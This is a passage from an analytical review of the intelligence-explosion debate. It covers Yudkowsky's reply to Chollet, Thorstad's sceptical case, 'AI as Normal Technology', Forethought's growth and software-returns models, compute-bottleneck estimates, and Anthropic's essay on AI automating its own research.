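Yudkowsky answered within weeks, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He knows of no major writer on the subject who thinks a mind can solve problems independently of its surroundings. He argues that the range of surroundings it can cope with is what matters. Human brains evolved on Earth but also work on the Moon, because the same laws of nature hold there. Our instincts may not be able to control an octopus's arms, but people could probably learn to control a robot octopus from a console, just as they learned to fly aeroplanes.

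He makes a similar argument about culture. Children need other people to develop normally, but they have nearly always had them, so evolution did not favour brains that could develop alone. Children's need for others is therefore weak evidence about what an engineer could build. The Go program AlphaGo began by learning from many human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none and surpassed every human player after three days of playing against itself.

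Yudkowsky also rejects an appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method beats random guessing when its results are averaged over all possible problems. He uses coin tosses to explain why this hardly matters. Laplace's rule says that after M heads and N tails, the probability of another head is

(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives a tail one chance in six. With a fair coin, it does no better than always guessing 50 per cent, but with a coin biased either way it soon does much better. A person is more general still, because a person would notice if heads and tails strictly alternated, a pattern the rule cannot detect. The theorem covers all conceivable worlds, including those without any patterns. Our world has many patterns, so one mind can be more general than another in every way that matters in practice.

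This shows that Chollet had not proved an explosion impossible, which is all that Yudkowsky was trying to show. The Go example doesn't show much more, because a machine can play millions of games against itself in isolation, and the rules determine at once who has won. To discover a drug or design a chip, a machine has to find out how real molecules and materials behave. Chollet's argument is sound as a warning about bottlenecks, because a mind needs surroundings it can learn from, and learning from them may be slow.

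Language models have since partly supported his view. They have no bodies, but they needed human culture, which they absorbed from an enormous amount of text. But they did so in months of training, and every copy of a trained model starts with all of it. A million copies run by one company would also hardly be a solitary mind, and they could develop methods and teach them to one another as people do.

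Chollet seems to have kept his general view. Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-made summary of his later interview on the Lex Fridman podcast, reports him as saying that intelligence arises from brain, body and environment together, and that accounts of an intelligence explosion ignore bottlenecks. In 2019 he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and published a set of visual puzzles called ARC to test this. When OpenAI's o3 model did well on them in December 2024, he called the result a genuine breakthrough, but said it was not yet a general intelligence because it still failed some very easy tasks.

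The leading models now solve most of the original puzzles, which makes it hard to argue that a mind needs a human body to deal with new problems. Their success doesn't test Chollet's claim about an intelligence explosion, because a model can get much better at puzzles without speeding up the development of its successor.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has written the most thorough sceptical introduction, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024). He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes the hypothesis that self-improving machines will then become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude beyond us.

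This takes more growth than people tend to realise. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes twenty. Many things grow quickly for a while and then level off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model of 1960 implied that it would be infinite by 2026. The United Nations later projected that it would level off at around 11 billion.

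A reader of *Summary*, an online digest of the paper, asked why growth had to be sustained when a few days of explosion might be enough. Thorstad answered that a short burst would resemble population growth since 1800, which was impressive but did not break history in two. The reader thought the break would come as soon as people were no longer the most intelligent beings. They were partly arguing about different things, because growth has to last for enough doublings rather than enough years, and ten doublings give a thousandfold increase whether they take ten days or a century.

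Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. He starts with the principle that extraordinary claims, meaning those that are improbable before we look at the evidence, require extraordinary evidence. He counts sustained hyperbolic growth as one of them. Another reader of *Summary* disagreed, citing research by David Roodman that found hyperbolic growth in the world economy over the very long run. On that view, the extraordinary claim would be that the pattern stops. The starting probability therefore depends on whether we look at the steady growth of rich countries in recent generations or at the last ten thousand years, and we can't use the principle to choose between them.

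His next reason, the most important, comes from economics. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new drug approvals in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

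The best-known example is the computer chip. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measure research productivity by dividing the growth that research achieves by the effective number of researchers. Chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but the effective number of researchers working on them grew about eighteen-fold, so research productivity fell by the same factor. Moore's law, which looks effortless on Kurzweil's graph, continued because companies kept adding people and money.

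Thorstad thinks machines might cope better than human researchers with the quantity of existing knowledge, which slows humans down. But he argues that the difficulty comes from the problem itself, whoever is working on it, so more capable researchers would still use up the ideas left to find.

His third reason is bottlenecks. If a tenth of a process can't be made faster, the whole can never run more than ten times as fast, and the same arithmetic damaged Loosemore and Goertzel's argument about experiments. Thorstad applies it to the parts of an algorithm and to the mines, factories and power stations that hardware depends on.

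In *Summary*, a second digest of the paper, one reader of Harris (2024) replied that the inputs to AI can often replace one another. A company that is short of data can look for algorithms that need less, or use computing power to generate more. Another reader asked why bottlenecks had not prevented machines from surpassing people at chess and Go. These are good reasons to think that any particular shortage could be overcome, though board games need few outside inputs. Thorstad also overstates his own result. He argues that a bottleneck will slow self-improvement, which could still leave it running ten times faster than today, but in his summary he writes that a single bottleneck is enough to "halt" it.

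The fourth reason is that physical limits will close off some routes to growth. The smallest transistors were only about ten atoms across, packing more of them together produces too much heat, and a new chip factory costs billions. These limits apply to shrinking transistors, but companies can also buy more chips. The world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, according to the title of an Epoch AI study cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). That pace can't last indefinitely either, since somebody has to pay for the chips and supply the electricity, but the limits on shrinking transistors have not yet stopped growth.

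Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, and found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance in each field.

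But whether an improvement counts as linear depends on the scale, which is as much a problem for sceptics as it was for Chalmers. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, in which a 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points every few years therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds of winning. Thorstad invited advocates to produce a plausible measure that shows exponential growth, and said that nobody had. Researchers have since proposed one, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, though the same problem with scales applies to it.

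### His objections to Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad then asks whether the leading philosophers have answered these doubts. The main support for the proportionality thesis is Chalmers's appeal to Turing, which Thorstad calls the "observational argument".

Thorstad replies that the Turing example is a single case, and that it comes from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries or run short of anything. Sceptics can accept that returns were high in the 1940s. The example also treats intelligence and the ability to design as the same thing. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they did not invent the computer. Chalmers could replace intelligence with design ability throughout, as he does when he restates the argument in terms of G, but then it is no longer obvious that the gap between Turing and an average person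 was small.

Thorstad sorts Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance, or difficulty of improvement, into three groups. In the first, Thorstad thinks Bostrom describes plausible improvements but expects too much from them. Programmers would no doubt improve the first brain emulation quickly, but not necessarily for long. A machine might well read the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has those books, and they have helped us only to a limited extent. The second group includes Bostrom's appeals to a single clever insight or a sudden shift to general reasoning. Thorstad says these merely restate the idea of an intelligence explosion without evidence.

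The third group misreads history. Bostrom derives infinite growth after 18 months by assuming that machines had been doubling in ability under roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that the effort behind chips grew eighteen-fold, and that ability did not grow in step with chips. He concludes that, with both errors corrected, the record points to strongly rising difficulty, which would not produce even exponential growth.

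He is right about both errors, but one matters much more than the other. Bostrom defines difficulty as the effort needed for each *unit* of improvement, while the eighteen-fold figure is the rise in effort for each *doubling*. At a doubling every two years, chips improved about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. If the effort behind a doubling rose only eighteen-fold, the effort per unit fell by a factor of roughly 165,000. For hardware, then, difficulty in Bostrom's sense fell almost as fast as he assumed.

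Another way to see this is to spread the eighteen-fold rise over the 21 or so doublings in the period. Each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. If machines did all the research on chips, and chips twice as good let them do twice as much of it, they would easily outrun a 14 per cent increase. The table compares three cases in which the first doubling takes a year:

| Assumption | First four doublings, in months | When the formula reaches infinity |
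|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes the same research, and twice the computing does twice the research | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Month 24 |
| Each doubling takes 14 per cent more research, and twice the computing does twice the research | 12, 6.9, 3.9, 2.2 | Month 28 |
| Each doubling takes 14 per cent more research, and twice the computing does 10 per cent more research | 12, 12.5, 13, 13.5 | Never |

The most famous number in the sceptics' case therefore delays the explosion by four months. The last row has no explosion because it includes the claim that more computing brings much less than proportionate gains in research. If research rose by a fixed amount with each doubling of computing, as a chess rating does, it would eventually grow too slowly to offset even mildly diminishing returns. Thorstad needs both diminishing returns and this claim about intelligence, for which his evidence is much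 weaker.

The calculation also covers only research. It ignores the years needed to build a chip factory, so month 28 is not a forecast. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* similarly argues that a simple model of software progress exaggerates the case for an explosion if progress depends on experiments as well as thinking, and those experiments still need as much computing as before.

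*Rebooting the singularity*, a 2025 forum post, announced a reply by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of Forethought to Thorstad and other critics. Its readers debated whether twice the computing would produce twice the research. One said that doubling a chatbot's thinking time does not make its answers twice as good. Kirk-Giannini answered that copies of an AI researcher would work on many tasks in parallel, not on a single answer. He imagined duplicating Ava, a gifted engineer. Every copy would be as good as the original, whereas a company has to accept less able people as it hires more. The reader accepted this for a few copies, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots.

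The reader's point about blind spots is a good reason to expect less than double the research. But on the figures for chips, the doublings would stop getting shorter only if research increased by less than 14 per cent, which is a much stronger claim.

### Growth models and the burden of proof

Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI made the general form of this reply in the discussion below Harris's digest. He said that standard models of economic growth predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most useful work and its output can pay for more AI. They do so even though they assume that ideas get harder to find. He cited a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, they weighed twelve arguments about whether AI would make growth roughly ten times faster, and gave it even odds of happening by the end of this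 century. Erdil and Besiroglu, with Barnett, later rejected the idea of a sudden jump, so a person can expect explosive growth without expecting an overnight takeover.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) confirms that the two ideas are compatible. Its model includes Bloom and colleagues' finding and still produces an explosion if better technology expands research capacity fast enough.

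Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle. He wrote that they obviously aren't, since an advocate can "just strengthen" their growth assumptions "proportionally". In the paper, he gives diminishing returns as one of five reasons for doubt and asks whether anyone has made an argument strong enough to overcome those reasons, which puts the burden of proof on advocates.

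Thorstad added that his subject was the technological singularity, not the economic one, which most economists regard as a fringe idea. Matthew Barnett saw no real distinction, because economists generally think that technological innovation drives long-run growth. Harris sided with Thorstad, arguing that machines that did most human jobs might speed up the economy enormously without being able to overpower us.

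Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant, proposed something in between, a world economy that grows more than tenfold in a decade, or more than about 26 per cent a year. That would be transformative, but it wouldn't require a machine a thousand times more intelligent than a person. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying. If they are right, most of the practical concern would remain even if Thorstad's argument against the strong version succeeded.

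The appeal to the burden of proof is fair against writers as confident as Good, or Loosemore and Goertzel. It is less useful to somebody who wants to know how likely an explosion is, because the claim could be true even if Chalmers and Bostrom argued badly for it. Thorstad notes that some advocates' growth models already include diminishing returns, but he doesn't examine whether those models meet the burden that the two philosophers failed to meet.

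Thorstad is also inconsistent about how much he has shown. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the working paper of the same title (Thorstad 2022), but calls them "undersupported" in the published abstract. Early in the published paper, he still writes that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". His arguments support the weaker claim in his conclusion, that the growth assumptions are less plausible than advocates suppose.

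One reader complained that Thorstad never says what evidence, short of an intelligence explosion, would change his mind. In 2013 Yudkowsky had asked both sides to name such evidence, and a sceptic could do so without conceding the argument. For example, Thorstad's case would be much weaker if AI systems did a growing share of AI research and each new generation took less time to develop than the last, with no increase in computing power or staff.

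*From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes a sensible middle position. It cites Thorstad to support the view that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, and accepts that frictions slow such growth in finite systems. But it says nobody knows when these frictions will set in for AI research, and recommends measuring over time how far AI is automating that research.

### AI as a normal technology

In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They focus less on growth curves than on workplaces such as hospitals, factories and offices. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI will be unimportant.

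They distinguish three processes that discussions of AI tend to run together:

1. Invention, in which researchers develop new methods, such as large language models.
2. Application, in which developers turn a method into a product that is reliable enough for a particular job.
3. Adoption, in which people and organisations take up the product and change the way they work.

Invention can be very fast, but the other two seldom are. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many put one where the steam engine had been, and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their factories around many smaller motors. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of the cases. Developers often find such faults only by trying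 a product in the real world, and they have to do that slowly where mistakes can kill people. This is partly why self-driving cars took so long.

This is the fullest account of bottlenecks in any of the sceptical introductions, and it explains how a model can pass a professional examination without changing the profession much. It is also a good answer to Urban, who describes a machine that goes from a physics theory to mastery of the world without needing anyone else to act.

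The best reply is that AI research may be the one field where the three processes hardly differ. A company that develops a better model can immediately use it to help build the next one. It doesn't need a regulator's permission or a new factory layout, and most mistakes only waste computing time rather than endanger lives. An intelligence explosion could therefore be well under way inside a few companies before hospitals have decided whether to buy the previous year's product.

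Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that research also depends on experiments, and that even a brilliant system would have to act through slow institutions. The need for experiments is relevant to whether an explosion happens, but most of their essay is about what an explosion would do to the world, which is where slow institutions matter. In terms of Nielsen's three events, that is the probability of C, the transformation of the world, given B, rapid self-improvement. A reader could accept everything they say about electricity and sepsis and still think rapid self-improvement more likely than not.

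Their historical examples also come from technologies that could not help with their own adoption. An electric motor can't redesign a factory, but a machine with human-level abilities could write the software that connects it to a company's records, retrain the staff and learn the job as a new employee does. That might shorten the decades of adoption considerably, but not to the weeks in which firms absorb new employees. A hospital can take on a doctor quickly because people have already settled who licenses doctors, who supervises them and who is to blame for their mistakes. They would have to settle all of that for a machine first.

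## Forethought's 2025 reports: the explosion as an economic model

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow institutions to hold AI back. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also expect institutions to be slow, but they doubt that this will slow the technology down. They work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might prepare for very advanced AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, though the abstract gives the period as "just a few years".

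They illustrate the pace by imagining the years since 1925 happening ten times faster. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev over Cuba.

### A century in a decade

Their argument runs:

1. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year.
2. A model of any given ability gets about ten times cheaper to run each year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together these trends let companies run 25 times as many AI researchers each year.
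3. Within two decades, AI systems will probably do as much research as people do. Total research effort will then grow at the AI rate.
4. Discoveries get harder to make, and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both, a century of progress in a decade requires effort to grow about 600-fold.
5. Even if training runs stop growing at that point and AI does not speed up its own improvement, effort would grow fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in the decade.

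This argument differs from Good's because its last step does not require machines to design better machines. In Nielsen's terms, it reaches C, the transformation of the world, without B.

MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment, and their projection still exceeds it by a factor of a thousand. But this allowance assumes that more thinking can make up for too few experiments. By Thorstad's arithmetic, if a tenth of research time is spent waiting, the speed-up can be at most tenfold, which is exactly what fitting a century of progress into a decade requires.

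They reply that progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while medicine lags. That is true, but the century they ask readers to imagine included penicillin, jet aircraft and nuclear power, all of which people had to make and test. A century's worth of progress concentrated in mathematics would be far less disruptive. They argue more convincingly that AI would design much more informative experiments and eventually build robots to carry them out, though they expect the robots to arrive gradually because people would have to help build the first ones.

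MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that AI improving its own software would produce accelerating progress. Two other Forethought reports examine that possibility in detail.

### A loop that needs no new chips

Sceptics often point out that chip factories take years to build. Eth and Davidson (2025) therefore ask, in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, what would happen if AI took over all AI research and the stock of chips never grew. Their definition of software includes training methods, data and the tools developers build around a model.

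They start with a toy example. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If it takes six, they need three months. If the first pattern continues, growth is hyperbolic and the formula reaches infinity at month eight. If the second continues, progress slows.

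The general model has one crucial quantity, the returns to research, r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort spent on it. One doubling of efficiency therefore requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last. Since twice as many AI researchers are now available, it takes

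2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

| r | Effort needed, compared with the previous doubling | First four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 |

Every row has diminishing returns, since each doubling takes more effort than the last. To rule out an explosion, a sceptic has to show that the effort more than doubles with each doubling, which means that r is below 1. Thorstad's figures for chips, where each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the last, correspond to an r of about 5. Davidson had earlier estimated about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips. He and Eth warn that these numbers may be too high because factories also improved through practice and economies of scale.

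Eventually r must fall to zero, because there is a limit to how good a program a fixed set of chips can run. Eth and Davidson, like Chalmers, doubt that this limit lies just above human ability.

### Where the estimates of r come from

Nobody can yet measure r for AI researchers, so Eth and Davidson use the record of human ones. They compare how quickly software became more efficient with how quickly the number of people working on it grew. Most of their figures come from Epoch AI:

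| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

Image recognition is the most relevant field because it uses neural networks, as language models do. But its plausible range is still 0.8 to 2.4, and Epoch estimated the number of researchers by counting people who had published papers. The highest figure, 3.5, comes from a field whose methods usually have little to do with modern AI.

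Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these figures omit. New software makes models more capable as well as cheaper, and developers keep improving them after the main training run. Counting both gains raises their best guess to between 1 and 4. But researchers have also had ever more computing power for experiments, and without that growth the range would fall to between 0.5 and 2. They put the chance of a software explosion, if hardware stayed fixed and nobody intervened, at 30 to 60 per cent. They hesitated to give a number because readers might attach too much importance to it.

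Five months later, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, made the adjustments one at a time:

| Adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch's figure for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
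| No larger scale of hardware offers fresh, easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden set out each step, so a reader can see how little it would take to change the answer. The first adjustment doubles r, a compromise between the factor of 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. But they trust the experiments more, and if they had used 1.7 and changed nothing else, their final estimate would have been 1.02, almost exactly on the dividing line.

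They give r a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation". Their probability of about 60 per cent that progress would accelerate comes from spreading the probability evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58 per cent of it above 1. The figure is a fair statement of their judgement, but it does not measure how often such loops accelerate.

### Fast progress without an explosion

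The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not its initial speed. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times faster, which gives it 900 times as much thinking. They expect software to improve only about eight times faster, with a range from 2 to 32, because the company has no extra computing power for experiments and because large numbers of researchers duplicate work.

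They assume that software has recently been doubling in efficiency every three months. At eight times the speed, it would double every eleven days.

Crowding also weakens the feedback. In their version of the formula, each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, and p is about 0.3 under their typical assumptions. With r at 2, doublings that began at 12 months would shorten to 10.8 and then 9.7 months, compared with 8.5 and 6 without crowding. With r at their central estimate of 1.2, each doubling would take about 97 per cent as long as the one before, a much slower acceleration than the word "explosion" suggests.

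Most of the speed-up therefore comes from the initial jump. If r were exactly 1, software would keep doubling every eleven days, which makes 32 doublings in the first year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power, so this would equal about four years of ordinary AI progress. They put the chance of more than three years' progress in one year at about 60 per cent, and of more than ten years' at about 20 per cent. They do not expect thirty years' progress in one year without a radically new approach to AI.

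*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction more generally. AI research can be very fast without amplifying itself, and it can begin to amplify itself before anyone notices an acceleration. A sceptic who proved that r was 0.9 would refute the intelligence explosion, but not the prediction of a year of very fast progress.

The initial jump is uncertain. Some of the evidence comes from a survey of five AI researchers, whose estimates of the speed-up in overall progress ranged from twofold to twentyfold. The estimated chance of ten years' progress in one year depends on an even rougher guess that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before reaching its limits.

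### Can thinking replace computing power?

All these estimates depend on what a company can achieve with far more researchers and no more chips. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, research needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so extra researchers without extra computing power are as useless as extra drivers without extra lorries. Above 1, thinking can largely make up for scarce computing power. Davidson and Houlden assume exactly 1, which means that a given percentage increase in thinking raises research effort by a fixed percentage, however much computing power there is.

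Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies' choices between researchers and computing power. If companies use much more of one input when it becomes relatively cheap, they can probably substitute it for the other. In the baseline version, the two inputs are strong substitutes, so an explosion could proceed on fixed hardware. Another version accounts for the increasing computing power needed for experiments near the scale of the largest models. The elasticity then falls to about zero, and an explosion would need more chips.

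The data alone aren't enough to choose between these versions, because the versions differ over what counts as a useful experiment. A calculation now costs less than it used to, but a full-size test of a leading model costs more. Whitfill and Wu warn that their data on computing power and wages are limited, and they later joined a larger group of economists in calling the findings inconclusive.

In his report with Eth, Davidson replies to the bottleneck objection that AI researchers would find several ways round it. With more efficient software, each experiment needs less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. With so many AI researchers, a company could check every experiment for mistakes and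 stop it as soon as the result was clear. It could also concentrate on improvements that need little training, such as better tools and instructions for an existing model.

These are good reasons to expect a large gain, but most of them work only once. If nine-tenths of experiments are wasted today, eliminating the waste makes research ten times more productive, but that gain can't be repeated. A thousandfold saving from smaller experiments is worth about ten doublings. The only gain that continues as software improves is that experiments take less compute, and Eth and Davidson concede that this fails if useful experiments have to grow along with the best models.

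The size of the leading models also explains a puzzling step in Davidson and Houlden's estimate. They give thinking and computing power equal weight in research. If the two had been growing equally fast, stopping the growth of one would halve r, from 4 to 2, and their later adjustments would bring it down to about 0.8. They reduce it only to 3, because the number of full-size experiments a company could run was not rising anyway. That is a reasonable argument, but the same growth in the size of experiments leads Whitfill and Wu to an elasticity of zero. The central estimate of r is above or below 1 depending on which interpretation is right.

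Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill are more pessimistic than Davidson. According to an automatically generated summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post based on their work, they give computing power about two-thirds of the weight. Doubling the number of researchers on fixed hardware would then raise research effort by only 26 per cent, and the returns would fall to about a third of their previous value, which is below 1. They propose giving teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power to measure how much it matters.

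For now, the most direct evidence is what researchers say. *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, reports that some of them expected to work 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. If research needed labour and computing power in fixed proportions, they would be 90 per cent slower. Their estimate favours Davidson, although it is a guess about conditions that few of them have experienced.

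People can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes a formula for the most that research can achieve with unlimited computing power when AI does a share α of the tasks and people must do the rest:

L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here L is what people achieve alone, and σ, which must be below 1, is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5, automating 90 per cent of the tasks allows at most a hundredfold gain, and automating 99 per cent at most a 10,000-fold gain. This limit disappears once AI can do every task, which is where Eth and Davidson's model begins, but the shortage of computing power remains.

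Developers also need months to train a leading model, and a new idea may be of little use until they have done so. Eth and Davidson answer that companies can use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, any number of them will fit within 20 months. Davidson estimates that retraining would make the time needed to reach superhuman AI up to three times longer. This answers the objection that training makes an explosion impossible, but gains used to shorten training can't also be used to make models more capable.

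### The loop through the whole economy

A company that is short of chips can also buy more of them. This wider loop is central to Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 review of explosive economic growth. Doubling both workers and machines roughly doubles output, and new ideas add more on top. Richer societies can build more machines, but they haven't used their wealth to produce ever more workers. AI that could do most human work would complete the loop by supplying that labour.

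Erdil and Besiroglu weighed this and two related arguments against nine objections, including regulation and shortages of physical inputs. They thought few of the objections were likely to be decisive, but that high confidence in explosive growth was still unwarranted. For these reasons, they gave even odds of explosive growth this century.

Erdil was also one of the researchers behind Epoch's estimates of r. Yet, as Davidson and Houlden report, he and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that a software explosion would improve algorithms by more than a factor of ten. The two views are compatible because an economy that automates everything can make more chips and run more experiments, while a company improving only its software has to manage with its existing hardware. The wider loop is therefore more plausible, but slower, because people or robots have to build the factories.

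### Is the loop already strong enough?

Forethought's two software reports begin on the day when AI takes over all AI research. In September 2026 Tom Cunningham, of the AI testing organisation METR, and eight other economists and researchers asked how strong the feedback is now. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, they measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. With their figures, the loop works like this:

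1. A 1 per cent gain in the efficiency of AI algorithms raises the score of the next model by about 0.065 points.
2. Each extra point makes AI research more productive by some percentage, which nobody has measured well.
3. A 1 per cent increase in research effort produces about 1 per cent more efficiency, since both have roughly tripled each year.
4. The gain therefore reproduces itself in full only if each point makes research about 15 per cent more productive.

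To estimate the missing percentage, Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That comes to about 9 per cent a point over 16 points, and the economists think even this is too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 per cent a point.

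At the higher figure, each improvement leads to a little over half of another. In terms of Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, the chain reaction dies out, but it still more than doubles the progress that people and new chips would produce alone. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening.

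The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent suggests. The 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, which can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would have averaged 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues assume a tripling each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold a year. With the tenfold estimate and their other figures unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already be sustaining itself.

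One reason to move the threshold the other way is Hans Gundlach and colleagues' finding that many improvements in algorithms help mainly in very large training runs. If so, a company whose AI system invented better algorithms might have to wait for enough chips to use them. But researchers may have found such algorithms only because they expected computing power to keep growing, and a company with fixed hardware would look for different ones.

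Even a loop that passes the threshold may soon fall back below it. Suppose that two parts of a training process each use half the computing power, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that part eventually needed almost no computing power, the efficiency of the whole process would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", particularly in work where a machine can quickly check whether it has succeeded. AI might therefore improve quickly at writing efficient code but slowly at medicine or management.

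*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that the loop can also run across companies. If they share their improvements, the industry can amplify its own progress even when no company could do so alone. Such an explosion would fit Hanson's long-held expectation that progress would come from many projects learning from one another.

Unlike most earlier writers, Cunningham and colleagues say which facts would change their answer. They ask companies to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Outsiders have almost no data on what companies spend running AI researchers, although that spending is part of the feedback the model is meant to measure.

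## Anthropic's When AI Builds Itself: the argument from measurements

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already published some figures of this kind in June 2026, in *When AI Builds Itself*. The essay, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, explains recursive self-improvement to readers who know little about AI. Favaro and Clark rely mainly on records of how their colleagues work.

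They use the term "recursive self-improvement" more narrowly than most writers, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. They say that Anthropic has not reached that point and may never reach it, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Their argument runs:

1. AI models can complete longer and longer tasks on their own, and the length doubles about every four months.
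2. Inside Anthropic, Claude already writes most of the code, and it can match or beat skilled people at running an experiment that somebody else has specified.
3. Most progress in AI comes from routine work of this kind, in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Great insights arrive years apart.
4. So automating the routine work speeds up progress even if people go on choosing what to work on.
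5. Claude is also getting better at choosing. If that continues, AI systems could eventually build their successors by themselves.

Doubts about whether machines could do this work took up much of Chalmers's paper, but they hardly arise here because Favaro and Clark can point to machines that already do part of it. The argument depends mainly on the fourth step.

Anthropic sells the models it is describing, and it chose which figures to publish. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* asked whether the essay was "marketing hype and bluster" and interpreted it as an argument for more computing power. By November the company was about to sell shares to the public, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* described the offering as possibly the biggest ever. These interests are a reason for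 caution, but the essay does more than promote the company. Favaro and Clark also want a way for companies in several countries to slow down together and verify that the others have done so, and they admit most of the weaknesses in their figures, usually in the footnotes.

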